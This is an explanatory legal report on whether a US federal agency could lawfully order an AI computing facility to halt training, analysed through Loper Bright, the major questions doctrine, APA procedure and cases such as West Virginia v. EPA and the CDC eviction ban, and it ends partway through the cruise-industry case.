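# Loper Bright, the major questions doctrine and agency power to halt AI computing facilities

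## What a halt order is and where an agency gets the power to issue one

A halt order is a government order that an artificial intelligence (AI) facility stop some or all of its computing, temporarily or permanently. In the United States, a federal agency may issue one only if Congress has given it that power in a statute. Since June 2024, federal courts have interpreted such statutes without deferring to the agency's reading. The Supreme Court has also asked for clear authorization from Congress for powers of great economic or political significance.

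Congress creates federal agencies by statute and defines what each may do, such as license nuclear reactors or limit pollution. Agencies "have only those powers given to them by Congress", as the Supreme Court wrote in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power-plant emissions. They have no general power to act for the public good. Lawyers call a grant of power from Congress a delegation. An official who wants to stop a data center therefore has to identify a delegation that covers such an order, and a company that disagrees can ask a federal judge to decide. A grave danger may affect how the judge reads the statute, but the agency still needs a statute that authorizes the order.

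### AI computing facilities and the ways to halt them

An AI computing facility is a data center, or part of one, whose chips train or run frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes warehouses of specialized chips that draw as much power as small cities. According to Epoch AI, individual sites range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overhead add another 20 to 50 percent.

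The chips in these buildings are used for training, the long computation that produces a model; post-training, the further work that adapts it for use; and inference, which is running the finished model, for instance to answer users' questions. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats restrictions on training, inference and post-training as separate capacities that a government might want. According to the paper, if a dangerous system already exists, limits on training matter less and the government has to restrict inference.

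A halt order can take at least four forms, which differ in cost and in the statutory language needed to support them.

| Halt | What stops | Main cost | Power the statute would have to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power | All computing at the site, including work for unrelated customers | All of the site's output, with its chips idle | To close a facility or disconnect its electricity |
| Stopping a training run | Work on a future model; the chips can still serve users | Delay to that model | To suspend the training or development of a model |
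| Suspending service to users | Access to an existing model, wherever it runs | Lost sales, and disruption for customers who depend on the model | To restrict the offering or use of a model |
| Barring new capacity | Construction, or the switching-on of more chips | Delay to projects that can run to tens of billions of dollars | To refuse permits, or to prohibit construction or installation |

Frontier facilities cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, so a construction ban is far more expensive when a finished hall is awaiting its last permit than before building starts.

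Statutory wording that covers one kind of halt does not easily cover another. A power to refuse building permits cannot stop a training run already under way. Authority to close "a facility" fits cutting off its electricity well, but it fits suspending a service badly if the company can serve the same model from another state. The Supreme Court reads such verbs closely. In February 2026, for example, it held six to three that the President's power to "regulate" importation under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not include imposing tariffs, as Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) reports.

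A training halt is harder to verify than a power cut because the chips keep running, so an inspector cannot tell from the electricity meter alone whether the company has obeyed. Someone has to monitor the workloads, one of the methods that *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* discusses. An agency also needs authority to compel this monitoring.

### An example order

Suppose Congress has passed a statute allowing the Secretary of Commerce to "take such measures as the Secretary deems necessary" against serious national security risks from advanced computing. The Secretary finds such a risk at one company's site, which has about 100,000 accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of AI) and 150 megawatts of IT power. The Secretary orders the company to stop all training there for 30 days but lets it keep serving users. Congress has passed no such law, and no Secretary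 has issued this order.

The site's computing speed follows from simple multiplication. If each accelerator performs about 10^15 operations a second, then 100,000 of them perform

10^5 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations a second.

Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the order prevents at most 2.6 × 10^26 operations of training. The real figure would be lower because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Operations per second measure a facility's capacity, and total operations measure the work that went into a model. Both measures matter to anyone drafting a compute threshold, the number that determines which models or facilities a law covers.

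The example site is ordinary by recent standards. Colossus 1 held the world record in September 2024 with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since that site's launch. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI covers average about 159 megawatts of IT power each, for a total of 15.7 gigawatts. New Carlisle has roughly seven times the power of the example site.

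The invented statute is broad, but it does not mention training, facilities or halts, and it sets no time limit. The government would argue that stopping a dangerous training run is plainly a "measure" against a risk. The company would answer that Congress meant milder measures, such as security standards or reports, and would have mentioned a shutdown if it had meant to authorize one.

### Rules and orders

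The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) governs how federal agencies act and how courts review their actions. It distinguishes between rules and orders. A rule, much like a small statute, usually sets what everyone in some class must do from now on. An order resolves a particular matter. If the Secretary announced that no facility faster than 10^20 operations a second may train a model without filing a safety report, that would be a rule. The instruction to one company to stop training for 30 days looks like an order.

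The distinction largely determines how fast an agency can act. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, sets out the steps in a publication titled *Administrative Procedure Act*. To make an ordinary rule, an agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, lets the public comment, and then publishes the final text, in most cases at least 30 days before it takes effect. The APA prescribes almost no procedure for an order unless another statute requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". The agency must then hold something close to a trial, normally before an administrative law judge. The invented statute contains no such phrase, so the APA itself would let the Secretary act quickly and with few formal steps.

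The company could still argue that the Secretary had made a rule. The definition of a rule in the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act* covers an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect", and an instruction to one firm about the next 30 days arguably has particular applicability and future effect. ACUS calls this wording somewhat confusing and explains that the drafters apparently added "or particular" to cover actions such as setting rates and approving corporate reorganizations. *Embedded Rules* describes how generations of lawyers learned to treat rules and orders as separate categories, despite the overlap between them.

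The argument is probably weak against an order that rests on facts about a single site, but it would be stronger if the Secretary sent the same letter to every large operator. If the government lost, a 30-day halt might have to wait 30 days to begin. *Government Organization and Employees*, the U.S. Code title that contains the APA, allows an agency to shorten that wait for good cause. Rulemaking that involves military or foreign affairs functions is exempt from notice and comment, though ACUS quotes a 1981 appeals court decision that such exceptions are to be "narrowly construed".

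Different protections apply when a company needs a license to operate. The *Administrative Procedure Act* counts permits, registrations and other forms of permission as licenses. Before an agency begins proceedings to suspend one, section 558 requires it to give the company written notice of the facts and a chance to comply. The agency may skip both steps if the company acted willfully or if public health, interest or safety requires it. These rules apply to a halt order written as a license suspension, but not to the example order, because the invented statute creates no license.

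Section 558 also codifies the principle that agencies have only delegated powers. It bars an agency from imposing a sanction or issuing an order "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law". The APA defines a sanction to include any prohibition or requirement "affecting the freedom of a person", and a corporation counts as a person, so a halt order is clearly a sanction.

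### What a court can set aside

A company can generally challenge an agency's action under the APA once the action is final and no other adequate remedy exists in court. Section 706, in the U.S. Code, lists six grounds on which a court must set the action aside. Two of them concern special cases, namely decisions made on the record of a formal hearing and facts that the court itself tries afresh. The company could use the other four against the example order:

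- The Secretary exceeded the authority that the statute gives. Here the company would say that "such measures" do not include a shutdown.
- The order is arbitrary, capricious or an abuse of discretion. The Secretary might have failed to explain why the halt lasts 30 days, or why it covers this site and leaves larger ones alone.
- The Secretary skipped a procedure that the law requires, such as notice and comment if the order is really a rule.
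- The order violates a constitutional right, for instance because the company had no fair chance to be heard.

Judges apply different standards to these grounds. Under the APA, they give some deference to an agency's policy choices and findings of fact, but they decide questions of law themselves. They would therefore be fairly lenient in reviewing the Secretary's technical finding that a training run poses a serious risk, but they would decide for themselves whether the statute allows a halt at all.

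The company can also ask a court to postpone the order's effective date while the case goes on, which section 705 allows to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury. A 30-day order would probably expire before final judgment, so the main dispute would be over postponement.

### When the statute is unclear

Most disputes over an agency's power arise because the statute can be read in more than one way. From 1984 to 2024, courts resolved these disputes with Chevron deference, which meant accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the court would have chosen another. Bullock (2024), in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, gives the example of a statute that let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". Manufacturers objected that motors of one to three horsepower are not small. The court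 found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the standards.

The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, holding that the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to decide questions of law for themselves. A court now looks for the best reading of the statute and gives the agency's view weight only to the extent that it is persuasive. For example, if a statute covered "small" motors, a judge would ask whether the best reading of "small" includes a three-horsepower motor.

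Agencies can still win under this approach. *The Supreme Court's Double Hammer to Agencies* (2024), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites a 2022 Medicare case in which everyone agreed that the text was ambiguous. The majority did not mention Chevron and ruled for the government because it thought the government's reading was better.

The best reading of a statute may also be that Congress left a choice to the agency. *Loper Bright* gives examples: some statutes expressly let an agency define a term, some let it fill in the details of a scheme, and some use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A reviewing court then decides the limits of the delegation and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. "Such measures as the Secretary deems necessary" looks like a delegation of this kind, but a court would still have to decide its limits.

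Under the major questions doctrine, an agency claiming a power of vast economic or political significance must show clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* that "a merely plausible textual basis" is not enough. The justices disagree on when and how the doctrine applies, as Crowell & Moring's *Major Questions, Major Drama* (2026) observes of the tariff case. The six justices in the majority there split over the doctrine's role.

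Under Chevron deference, the Secretary could have defended the example order by showing that "measures" could reasonably be read to include a halt. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge decides what an unclear statute means and would have to agree that this reading is the best one. The words "deems necessary" help the Secretary show that some action was needed, but they help less in showing that a shutdown is the kind of action Congress allowed. The major questions doctrine concerns how clear the statute must be. If the judge also regards the power to stop AI training as a major question, the Secretary's task is harder still, because the invented statute never mentions stopping anything.

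## Reading the statute without deference to the agency

A judge looking for the best reading of "measures" would start from *Loper Bright* itself, which began as a dispute over observers on herring boats. The Magnuson-Stevens Act, the main federal fisheries statute, lets the National Marine Fisheries Service require vessels to carry observers who collect conservation data. The Act names three groups that must pay for observers and caps the fees for two of them at 2 or 3 percent of the value of the catch. It has no similar terms for Atlantic herring boats.

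In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service adopted a rule that made herring boats pay for observers. It aimed to put observers on half the trips by vessels with certain permits. If the government did not supply an observer, the owner had to hire one for up to $710 a day, which by the Service's estimate could cut annual returns by up to 20 percent. Two groups of fishing companies sued, and both lost on appeal. In one case, the D.C. Circuit found the Magnuson-Stevens Act unclear and deferred to the Service. Judge Walker dissented because Congress had expressly provided for industry-paid observers in other fisheries but had said nothing about herring.

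The Supreme Court agreed to consider only whether to keep Chevron deference. It ended the doctrine 6–3 and returned the cases to the lower courts without deciding whether herring boats have to pay. In May 2026 the dispute was back in the First Circuit and the government might have been reconsidering the rule, according to the New Civil Liberties Alliance's podcast episode *Loper Bright Keeps Reshaping Agency Power* (2026).

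### Why judges decide what a statute means

The majority relied on section 706 of the APA, under which the reviewing court "shall decide all relevant questions of law". The section prescribes deference for policy choices and some findings of fact but not for legal questions, so Chief Justice Roberts concluded that Congress had left legal questions to the courts' independent judgment.

Justice Kagan replied in dissent that section 706 does not prescribe a fresh look at legal questions either. In her view, a judge who asks whether an agency's reading is reasonable is still deciding a question of law. She also cited cases from just before the APA in which the Court had deferred, including a 1944 decision that accepted the labor board's view that newsboys were "employees". The majority answered that those cases concerned how a term applied to particular facts. The section's text is compatible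 with both positions, but lower courts must follow the majority's. The holding interprets a statute, not the Constitution, as Sohoni notes in *Chevron's Legacy*. Congress could therefore change it, and it does not directly govern cases under statutes that exclude APA review.

Chevron deference treated an unclear statute as a sign that Congress wanted the agency to choose its meaning. The Loper Bright majority found this unrealistic, since many ambiguities are accidents. It saw no reason for judges to do less to find a statute's best meaning when an agency is involved than when two private companies dispute it. The Supreme Court wrote that if an agency's interpretation "is not the best, it is not permissible." Judges' tools for finding the best meaning include the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding provisions, established rules of interpretation and, for some judges, the record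 of how Congress drafted the law.

The majority also held that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it, which matters to an agency that wants to use an old statute against a new technology. General words can cover inventions their drafters never imagined, but the agency cannot give those words a wider meaning just because the technology has become more dangerous.

The Sixth Circuit applied this approach to net neutrality in January 2025. The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) 2024 rules would have stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful traffic. They depended on classifying broadband as a "telecommunications service", which federal law regulates much more heavily than an "information service". The FCC had reversed its classification more than once since 2015, and under Chevron the D.C. Circuit had upheld both versions. The Sixth Circuit asked instead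 which classification was correct, decided that broadband providers offer an information service, and set aside the rules. Unless another court disagrees, a later FCC cannot restore them by reinterpreting the same words.

### How much the agency's view still counts

A judge may still give weight to an agency's view, a practice lawyers call Skidmore respect, after *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). The weight depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how sound its reasoning is and how consistent it has been. The Supreme Court considers an interpretation especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time the statute passed and has kept to it since. The agency's view may also be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, but it never binds the judge.

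To defend the example order, the Secretary of Commerce could explain how training works and why some dangers arise before a company releases a model. That might persuade a judge that "measures" sensibly includes a stop. The Secretary could not cite a settled practice, because the order would be the first of its kind. If the department had earlier told Congress that the statute allowed only reporting requirements, the company would use that statement against the department.

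Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, found a handful of decisions that used the Skidmore factors against an agency, for example because it had departed from its past practice. Their data suggest that Skidmore respect rarely changes the result. Agencies won 55 percent of the 49 cases in which judges had to settle the meaning of an unclear text themselves. In 15 of those cases the judges applied some part of Skidmore, and agencies won 53 percent of them, though 15 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect.

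Earlier holdings that upheld specific agency actions under *Chevron* remain precedent after *Loper Bright*, and their reliance on *Chevron* is not enough reason to overrule them. *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright* argues that courts should demand an extraordinary justification before they reopen such holdings.

How far this protection extends is still unsettled. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), by a lawyer who represented some of the fishing companies, describes two open questions. One is whether the protection covers only the particular action or also the interpretation behind it. The other is whether it applies to appeals court decisions as well as Supreme Court decisions. The answers could affect a halt order under an older statute. No court in the Chevron era ruled on a halt to AI computing, so the government would have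 no protected action to cite, but it might have a protected interpretation of some broad phrase.

### When Congress leaves the choice to the agency

The most useful part of *Loper Bright* for an agency concerns statutes whose best reading leaves it a choice. The judge has to respect such a delegation, but also fixes its boundaries and checks for "reasoned decisionmaking" within them. The Supreme Court described three kinds of delegation:

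- Congress may let an agency define a term. One of the Court's examples requires companies to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the Commission defines it by regulation.
- Congress may set up a scheme and let an agency fill in the details. The Court took this description from a case of 1825.
- Congress may let an agency act under a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". Under one statute, for instance, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must regulate certain power-plant emissions if its Administrator finds regulation "appropriate and necessary".

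Congress doesn't need to use particular words to delegate in these ways, as Sohoni observes of the statutes the Court cited. Much will therefore depend on how readily judges recognize a delegation. Goodwin and Holm note that it is also unclear whether the Court meant its list to be complete.

The Fifth Circuit considered an agency's power to define statutory terms in *Mayfield v. Department of Labor*, in September 2024. Federal law exempts executive, administrative and professional employees from overtime pay, and it lets the Secretary of Labor define and delimit those terms. The department had long required a minimum salary for the exemption, and in 2019 it raised that minimum to $684 a week. A Texas restaurant operator objected that the statute concerns the work people do and does not mention pay. The court found that Congress had expressly delegated authority to the Secretary, and it upheld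 the rule because salary is a reasonable indication of whether someone is an executive or professional.

The court added that this power has limits. In November 2024 a federal district court in Texas enforced them, striking down a much larger increase because the new salary level would have largely displaced the test of what employees actually do. Both rules rested on the same statutory words, so an agency with a power to define can win on a moderate use of it and lose on an extreme one. An agency that stretched a definition to cover a halt to AI computing facilities would risk losing too.

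*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an agency's judgment within the limits a statute sets. The Surface Transportation Board had approved a railway of about 88 miles in Utah after an environmental review of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit faulted the Board for saying too little about the oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that judges interpret a statute afresh, but when an agency exercises discretion under one, they ask only whether it acted reasonably and explained itself. The Court left it mainly to the agency to decide how much detail a review needs and how far to trace indirect effects.

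This reasoning would help the Secretary defend a technical finding about a training run. But *Seven County* arose under an environmental statute that requires agencies to study consequences without dictating their decisions. A court might examine the record more closely when the agency has ordered a company to stop work.

### Small electric motors under the old and new questions

*National Electrical Manufacturers Ass'n v. United States Department of Energy* (2011) concerned the term "small electric motor," which Congress had defined more technically than the ordinary meaning of "small" suggests. According to Midpage's summary of the case, the definition covers a type of general-purpose motor built in a "two-digit frame" series under MG1-1987, an industry standard. Frame numbers describe a motor's physical dimensions. The Department of Energy applied its efficiency standards to motors from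 a quarter of a horsepower to three horsepower. The manufacturers argued that the definition clearly excluded motors above one horsepower, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit ruled against them by two votes to one.

Under Chevron, the department would have won as long as the definition was unclear and its own reading was reasonable, even if the judges thought the manufacturers' reading was somewhat better.

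Today a judge would have to decide whether a three-horsepower motor actually falls within the definition. The judge would read the statute together with MG1-1987 and determine whether Congress, by referring to the standard, also adopted a limit on horsepower. If it did, the manufacturers win, even if the department's policy is sensible. If Congress meant only to adopt the frame sizes, the department wins for any motor built in those frames. The department's engineers could help by explaining how the industry used the standard when Congress wrote the definition. If the arguments are almost equally strong, the judge still has to choose, without giving the department the benefit of the doubt as courts once did.

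Bullock expected lawsuits like this one to succeed more often without Chevron. The motor rule may be safe, since the 2011 decision upheld a specific agency action. The department would also have a stronger case if Congress had authorized it to decide which motors count as small. The judge would then ask whether three horsepower was within the department's discretion.

### "Such measures as the Secretary deems necessary"

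For the example order, the judge has to decide what this whole phrase delegates, and each side can find support in *Loper Bright*.

The government would first rely on the phrase "deems necessary". One of the statutes that the Supreme Court cited as a flexible delegation depends on "the judgment of" the EPA Administrator, and "deems" gives an official at least as much room. The government would add that a 30-day stop is a "measure" in ordinary English, and that Congress used this broad word without listing what it covers. The statute is also aimed at serious national security risks, and it would be of little use against a danger that arises during a training run if the Secretary could demand only reports and security plans.

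The company would answer that "deems" modifies only "necessary", so the court decides what counts as a measure. *Loper Bright* supports the company because the majority thought deference least appropriate when the ambiguity concerns the scope of the agency's own power. The company could also distinguish the EPA example, in which Congress specified both the target and the action. The words "appropriate and necessary" guided EPA's decision whether to regulate power plants. The invented statute leaves open both whether to act and what kind of action to take.

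Both sides could draw comparisons with the fisheries statute. It lets fishery plans "prohibit, limit, condition, or require the use" of certain gear and vessels, and a later clause allows "other measures" that are "necessary and appropriate" for conservation. The company would argue that Congress writes "prohibit" when it wants to authorize a prohibition. The government would reply that a list of specific powers can narrow the general phrase that follows it, and that the invented statute has no such list to narrow "measures". The Supreme Court did not decide how far the "other measures" clause reaches.

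The government probably has the better argument for this order on the statute's text alone, because the order lasts a short time, affects one site, and lets the company continue serving users. The argument would be much weaker for a permanent closure or an industry-wide ban on training. It also depends on the judge applying ordinary methods of interpretation and not demanding clear authorization from Congress.

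Even if "measures" includes a temporary stop, the Secretary has to give reasons for this one. In the record, the Secretary should connect the risk to the training run at this site and explain why a milder step, such as closer monitoring, would not be enough. *Seven County* favors the Secretary on these points because they involve predictions and technical judgment.

### How agencies have fared since 2024

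Goodwin and Holm examined 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. They counted a decision as a win for the agency if the court accepted its interpretation, even if the agency's rule later failed for another reason.

| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier decision had settled the meaning | 5 | 5 | 100% |
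| The text was clear | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Congress had delegated discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading of an unclear text | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

Agencies almost always won when the court found a delegation of discretion. This suggests that the government, in defending the example order, should put most of its effort into showing that "deems necessary" is such a delegation. But the 89 percent figure does not measure the chances of an agency that merely argues for a delegation, because an agency has already won the hardest part of its case once a judge finds that Congress left the choice to it. The 21 percent figure has a similar problem, since a judge may well call a text clear because the agency's reading seems plainly wrong.

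For this reason, the authors' suggestion that agencies try to show that a statute is ambiguous seems doubtful. They assume that a court must find ambiguity before it looks for the best reading. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation objects that *Loper Bright* contains no such requirement, and the opinion supports the objection, since it has judges look for the best reading whether or not the text is ambiguous.

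Barnett and Walker's *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* found that agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when the federal appeals courts applied Chevron deference than when they did not. It covers 1,558 agency interpretations that the courts reviewed from 2003 through 2013, of which they upheld 71 percent. A fall to 57 percent would be a drop of 14 points. Sohoni quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thought a 3 or 4 percent rise in the rate of invalidation would be surprisingly small and a 30 or 40 percent rise shockingly large.

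The change in win rates cannot be attributed to *Loper Bright* alone. *Deference Realities* (2026), a study of about 500,000 published decisions, identifies many obstacles to drawing simple conclusions from such rates. For instance, if agencies and companies expect courts to defer less, agencies may adopt more cautious rules and companies may bring weaker lawsuits. Both changes would raise the agencies' win rate and hide part of *Loper Bright*'s effect.

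The kind of agency action also seems to matter. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, found that in the first six months after the decision, lower federal courts struck down new rules almost 84 percent of the time. They upheld other agency actions, particularly orders, more than 60 percent of the time. Craig thinks many of the rules would have failed under Chevron too. A halt order would benefit if courts treated it like other orders, but they might view it with the same suspicion as a new rule because it would be the first use of a new power.

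At a tax conference in January 2026, a Treasury attorney said the department now sets out its legal authority near the start of its rules, Shaw reports in *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg 'Tsunami'*. An agency could do the same in a halt order by identifying the provision it relies on and explaining why that provision authorizes a halt.

### Expertise and the regulation of AI

Near the end of her dissent, Justice Kagan listed subjects on which she expected courts to take a commanding role, including "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" She argued that filling many gaps in statutes requires technical knowledge or a choice between policies, and that judges are poorly placed to supply either. Her examples include whether a certain polymer is a "protein" and whether a population of squirrels is "distinct" from others. Agencies answer to an elected President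 and employ scientists who can study such matters.

A similar problem would arise if Congress restricted the training of models with "dangerous capabilities" and left the phrase undefined. A judge could not determine from a dictionary whether it covers a model that finds flaws in software but cannot exploit them. Bullock expected the loss of deference to hurt AI policy more than most fields, because the technology changes quickly and systems develop abilities nobody predicted. Agencies would also have more trouble applying statutes older than the technology, and might avoid controversial interpretations.

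The majority thought these fears exaggerated. It noted that judges decided technical questions before 1984 and that they have help from the parties and the agency's experts. There is also evidence that little has changed in practice. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016. A Justice Department lawyer quoted by Shaw said agencies' win rate had held steady at about 60 percent and saw no "massive unwinding" of regulation. *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright* found that the decision was absent from most major health cases.

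These observations come mostly from established fields, where agencies work under detailed statutes and decades of precedent. An official halting AI training would have much less statutory detail and precedent to rely on. Justice Kagan's warning is therefore more persuasive for a halt order than for a typical tax or health rule. It applies less to purely factual disputes, such as whether a company's test results are reliable, because courts still defer to agencies on facts after *Loper Bright*.

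Questions that mix law and fact are the most uncertain. Justice Kagan pointed out that courts often establish what a term means by deciding whether it covers a particular case, as with the newsboys. The majority did not say clearly how judges should treat such questions, and even the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which welcomes the decision, calls the appropriate level of deference unclear. In the example order, the Secretary's finding that the training run poses a "serious" national security risk mixes law and fact. The company would argue that the Secretary misunderstood what Congress meant by "serious", which a judge decides afresh. The government would argue that the finding is a judgment about technical evidence, which a judge reviews only for reasonableness.

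## Judging whether a halt raises a major question

A judge who thinks that "measures" probably includes a temporary stop may still rule against the Secretary of Commerce if the power to stop AI training is a major question. Justice Kagan's dissent in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the leading case, divides the majority's test into two steps. The court first decides whether the agency claims an extraordinary power, based on the power's history, breadth, and economic and political significance. If so, the agency must point to "clear congressional authorization".

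*West Virginia* concerned the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 rule on carbon dioxide from existing power plants. The Clean Air Act told EPA to base emission limits on the "best system of emission reduction". EPA had always chosen equipment or practices that made each plant run more cleanly, but this time its "system" included shifting electricity production from coal to natural gas, and from both to renewables. EPA expected coal's share of generation to fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent by 2030.

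At the first step, the majority found EPA's claim extraordinary because the agency was using a rarely invoked provision to restructure a national market. At the second, the only support it found for the claim was the word "system", which it called "an empty vessel". EPA lost 6–3. Justice Kagan complained that the majority did not seriously discuss the statute's meaning until page 27 of a 30-page opinion. A judge who takes the steps in this order is already skeptical of the agency before interpreting the statute.

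### The signs of an extraordinary power

The Supreme Court has set no threshold in dollars or in people affected. Its opinions point to recurring signs, many of which Justice Gorsuch collected in a concurrence in *West Virginia*:

- The action is very large in economic terms. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court rejected the Secretary of Education's plan to cancel $430 billion of student debt for 43 million borrowers.
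- The subject is politically controversial. *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) concerned a rule under which 84 million workers had to get a COVID-19 vaccine or take weekly tests. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued it while Congress and state legislatures were debating such mandates.
- The agency has found a new use for an old statute. OSHA had never imposed such a mandate in its half century of existence.
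- A minor provision has to support a large power. EPA had used its provision only a handful of times since 1970, and the majority called it a "backwater".
- The subject lies outside the agency's expertise. EPA had told Congress, in a request for funds, that projecting trends in electricity transmission took expertise it had not traditionally needed.
- Congress has considered bills on the point and not passed them. It had repeatedly rejected trading schemes for carbon emissions like the one EPA adopted, and it considered more than 80 bills on student loans in a single two-year term.

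Several signs of a major question usually appear together, and the vaccine rule showed at least five. It applied to employers with at least 100 workers, and the Court blocked it in January 2022, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor*. A summary on JD Supra says the majority noted that Congress had passed major laws on the pandemic but had declined to enact anything similar to the rule. The majority also thought OSHA's statute covered workplace hazards, whereas people can catch COVID-19 anywhere.

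No single sign is essential. The student loan program was well within the Secretary of Education's usual work, but the Supreme Court still struck down his loan forgiveness plan. Justice Barrett, who agreed, wrote that the doctrine "is not an on-off switch". In her view, each additional sign makes it less likely that Congress gave an agency the power without saying so more clearly.

The justices disagree about the relevance of bills that Congress did not pass. Justice Kagan objected that a later Congress's failure to act is not evidence of what an earlier Congress meant. Justice Gorsuch answered that the Court uses such bills only to decide whether a question is major, not to interpret the statute. His distinction is real, but it helps an agency little, because whether the question is major determines how clear the statute has to be.

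This leaves trial judges much freedom. Legal Planet's *Another Worrisome Signal from the Supreme Court* (2021) remarked that vast significance seems to be "somewhat in the eyes of the beholder". The Cato Institute's *Some Answers about Major Questions* criticized the *West Virginia* majority for giving lower courts little guidance.

Political controversy is the clearest sign that the example order raises a major question, because whether and how to restrain AI development is openly debated across the country. The agency's expertise is harder to judge. The invented statute names the Secretary of Commerce and concerns advanced computing, which supports the agency's claim to expertise, but the Secretary has no experience of deciding when a training run is too dangerous to continue. Whether the order's economic significance is also a sign depends on what the court measures.

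### How a list narrowed the power to fight disease

*Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), a case about evictions, is the closest to the example order in its wording. In March 2020 Congress banned evictions for 120 days from properties with federal assistance or federally backed loans, and it let the ban expire in July. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then imposed its own ban on all residential properties nationwide. Violators faced fines of up to $250,000 and a year in jail. Congress extended this ban once, for a month, and the CDC extended it several times. It lapsed on July 31, 2021. Three days later the CDC issued a new version for counties with substantial or high transmission, which the Supreme Court ended on August 26.

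The CDC based its eviction ban on section 361(a) of the Public Health Service Act of 1944. The section's first sentence authorizes regulations that the Surgeon General judges "necessary" to prevent diseases from spreading between states. The second sentence allows the Surgeon General, in carrying out these regulations, to provide for inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, the destruction of infected animals or articles, "and other measures". Read alone, the first sentence seems to cover an eviction ban, since people who lose their homes may move to another state and take the virus with them.

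The majority held that the second sentence illustrates what the first allows. Everything on the list identifies, isolates or destroys the disease itself. An eviction ban works much less directly, because only some evicted tenants would cross a state line and only some of those would be infected. Past regulations under the section had mostly quarantined infected people or banned the sale of animals that carry disease, such as small turtles with salmonella.

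In dissent, Justice Breyer read the same two sentences the other way. He thought the first plainly covered eviction bans, which health officials had used against influenza in 1920, and the second added powers over personal property. He quoted a drafter's testimony to Congress that the second sentence was meant to "expressly authorize" inspections and other steps needed to enforce quarantine. He added that quarantine, which everyone agreed the statute permits, arguably restricts people more than a limit on evictions does. The drafter's testimony is good evidence for his view, but lower courts must follow the majority.

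The majority considered the size of the power only after interpreting the text this way. "Even if the text were ambiguous," it wrote, the scope of the CDC's claim would count against the government. The ban covered at least 80 percent of the country, including between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. Congress had provided nearly $50 billion in emergency rental assistance, which the majority treated as a reasonable proxy for the ban's economic impact. The ban also intruded on the landlord-tenant relationship, which state law normally governs. The majority added that Congress must use "exceedingly clear language" to significantly alter the government's power over private property, and data centers are also private property.

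Two differences from the CDC's eviction ban help the Secretary of Commerce. First, the hypothetical statute has no list of milder measures. If Congress had written "reports, inspections, security standards and other measures", a company could argue that a shutdown is as unlike those measures as an eviction ban is unlike fumigation. Second, stopping a dangerous training run acts directly on the source of the danger, without the intermediate steps that weakened the CDC's argument.

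The Secretary of Commerce's case is weaker because the two statutes have similar limits. The majority saw no limit on the CDC's claimed power except that the CDC had to consider a measure necessary, and it asked whether the CDC could then order free grocery deliveries or free computers for people working from home. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Secretary of Education could "waive or modify" legal provisions on student aid as he "deems necessary" in an emergency, but the Court still held that the statute did not authorize his loan plan. These cases suggest that such language would not justify a drastic order by the Secretary of Commerce either.

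### Stopping the cruise industry

The CDC also used section 361 to halt an entire industry. Its "no-sail orders" stopped cruise operations from March through October 2020, according to *State of Florida v. Becerra* (2021), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The CDC then issued a "conditional sailing order" to reopen the industry in four phases, and Florida sued over that order. The state's complaint argued that the CDC has no authority to lock down entire industries nationwide for a year, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *AG Moody Wins Legal Battle on Cruise Industry Lockdown*.

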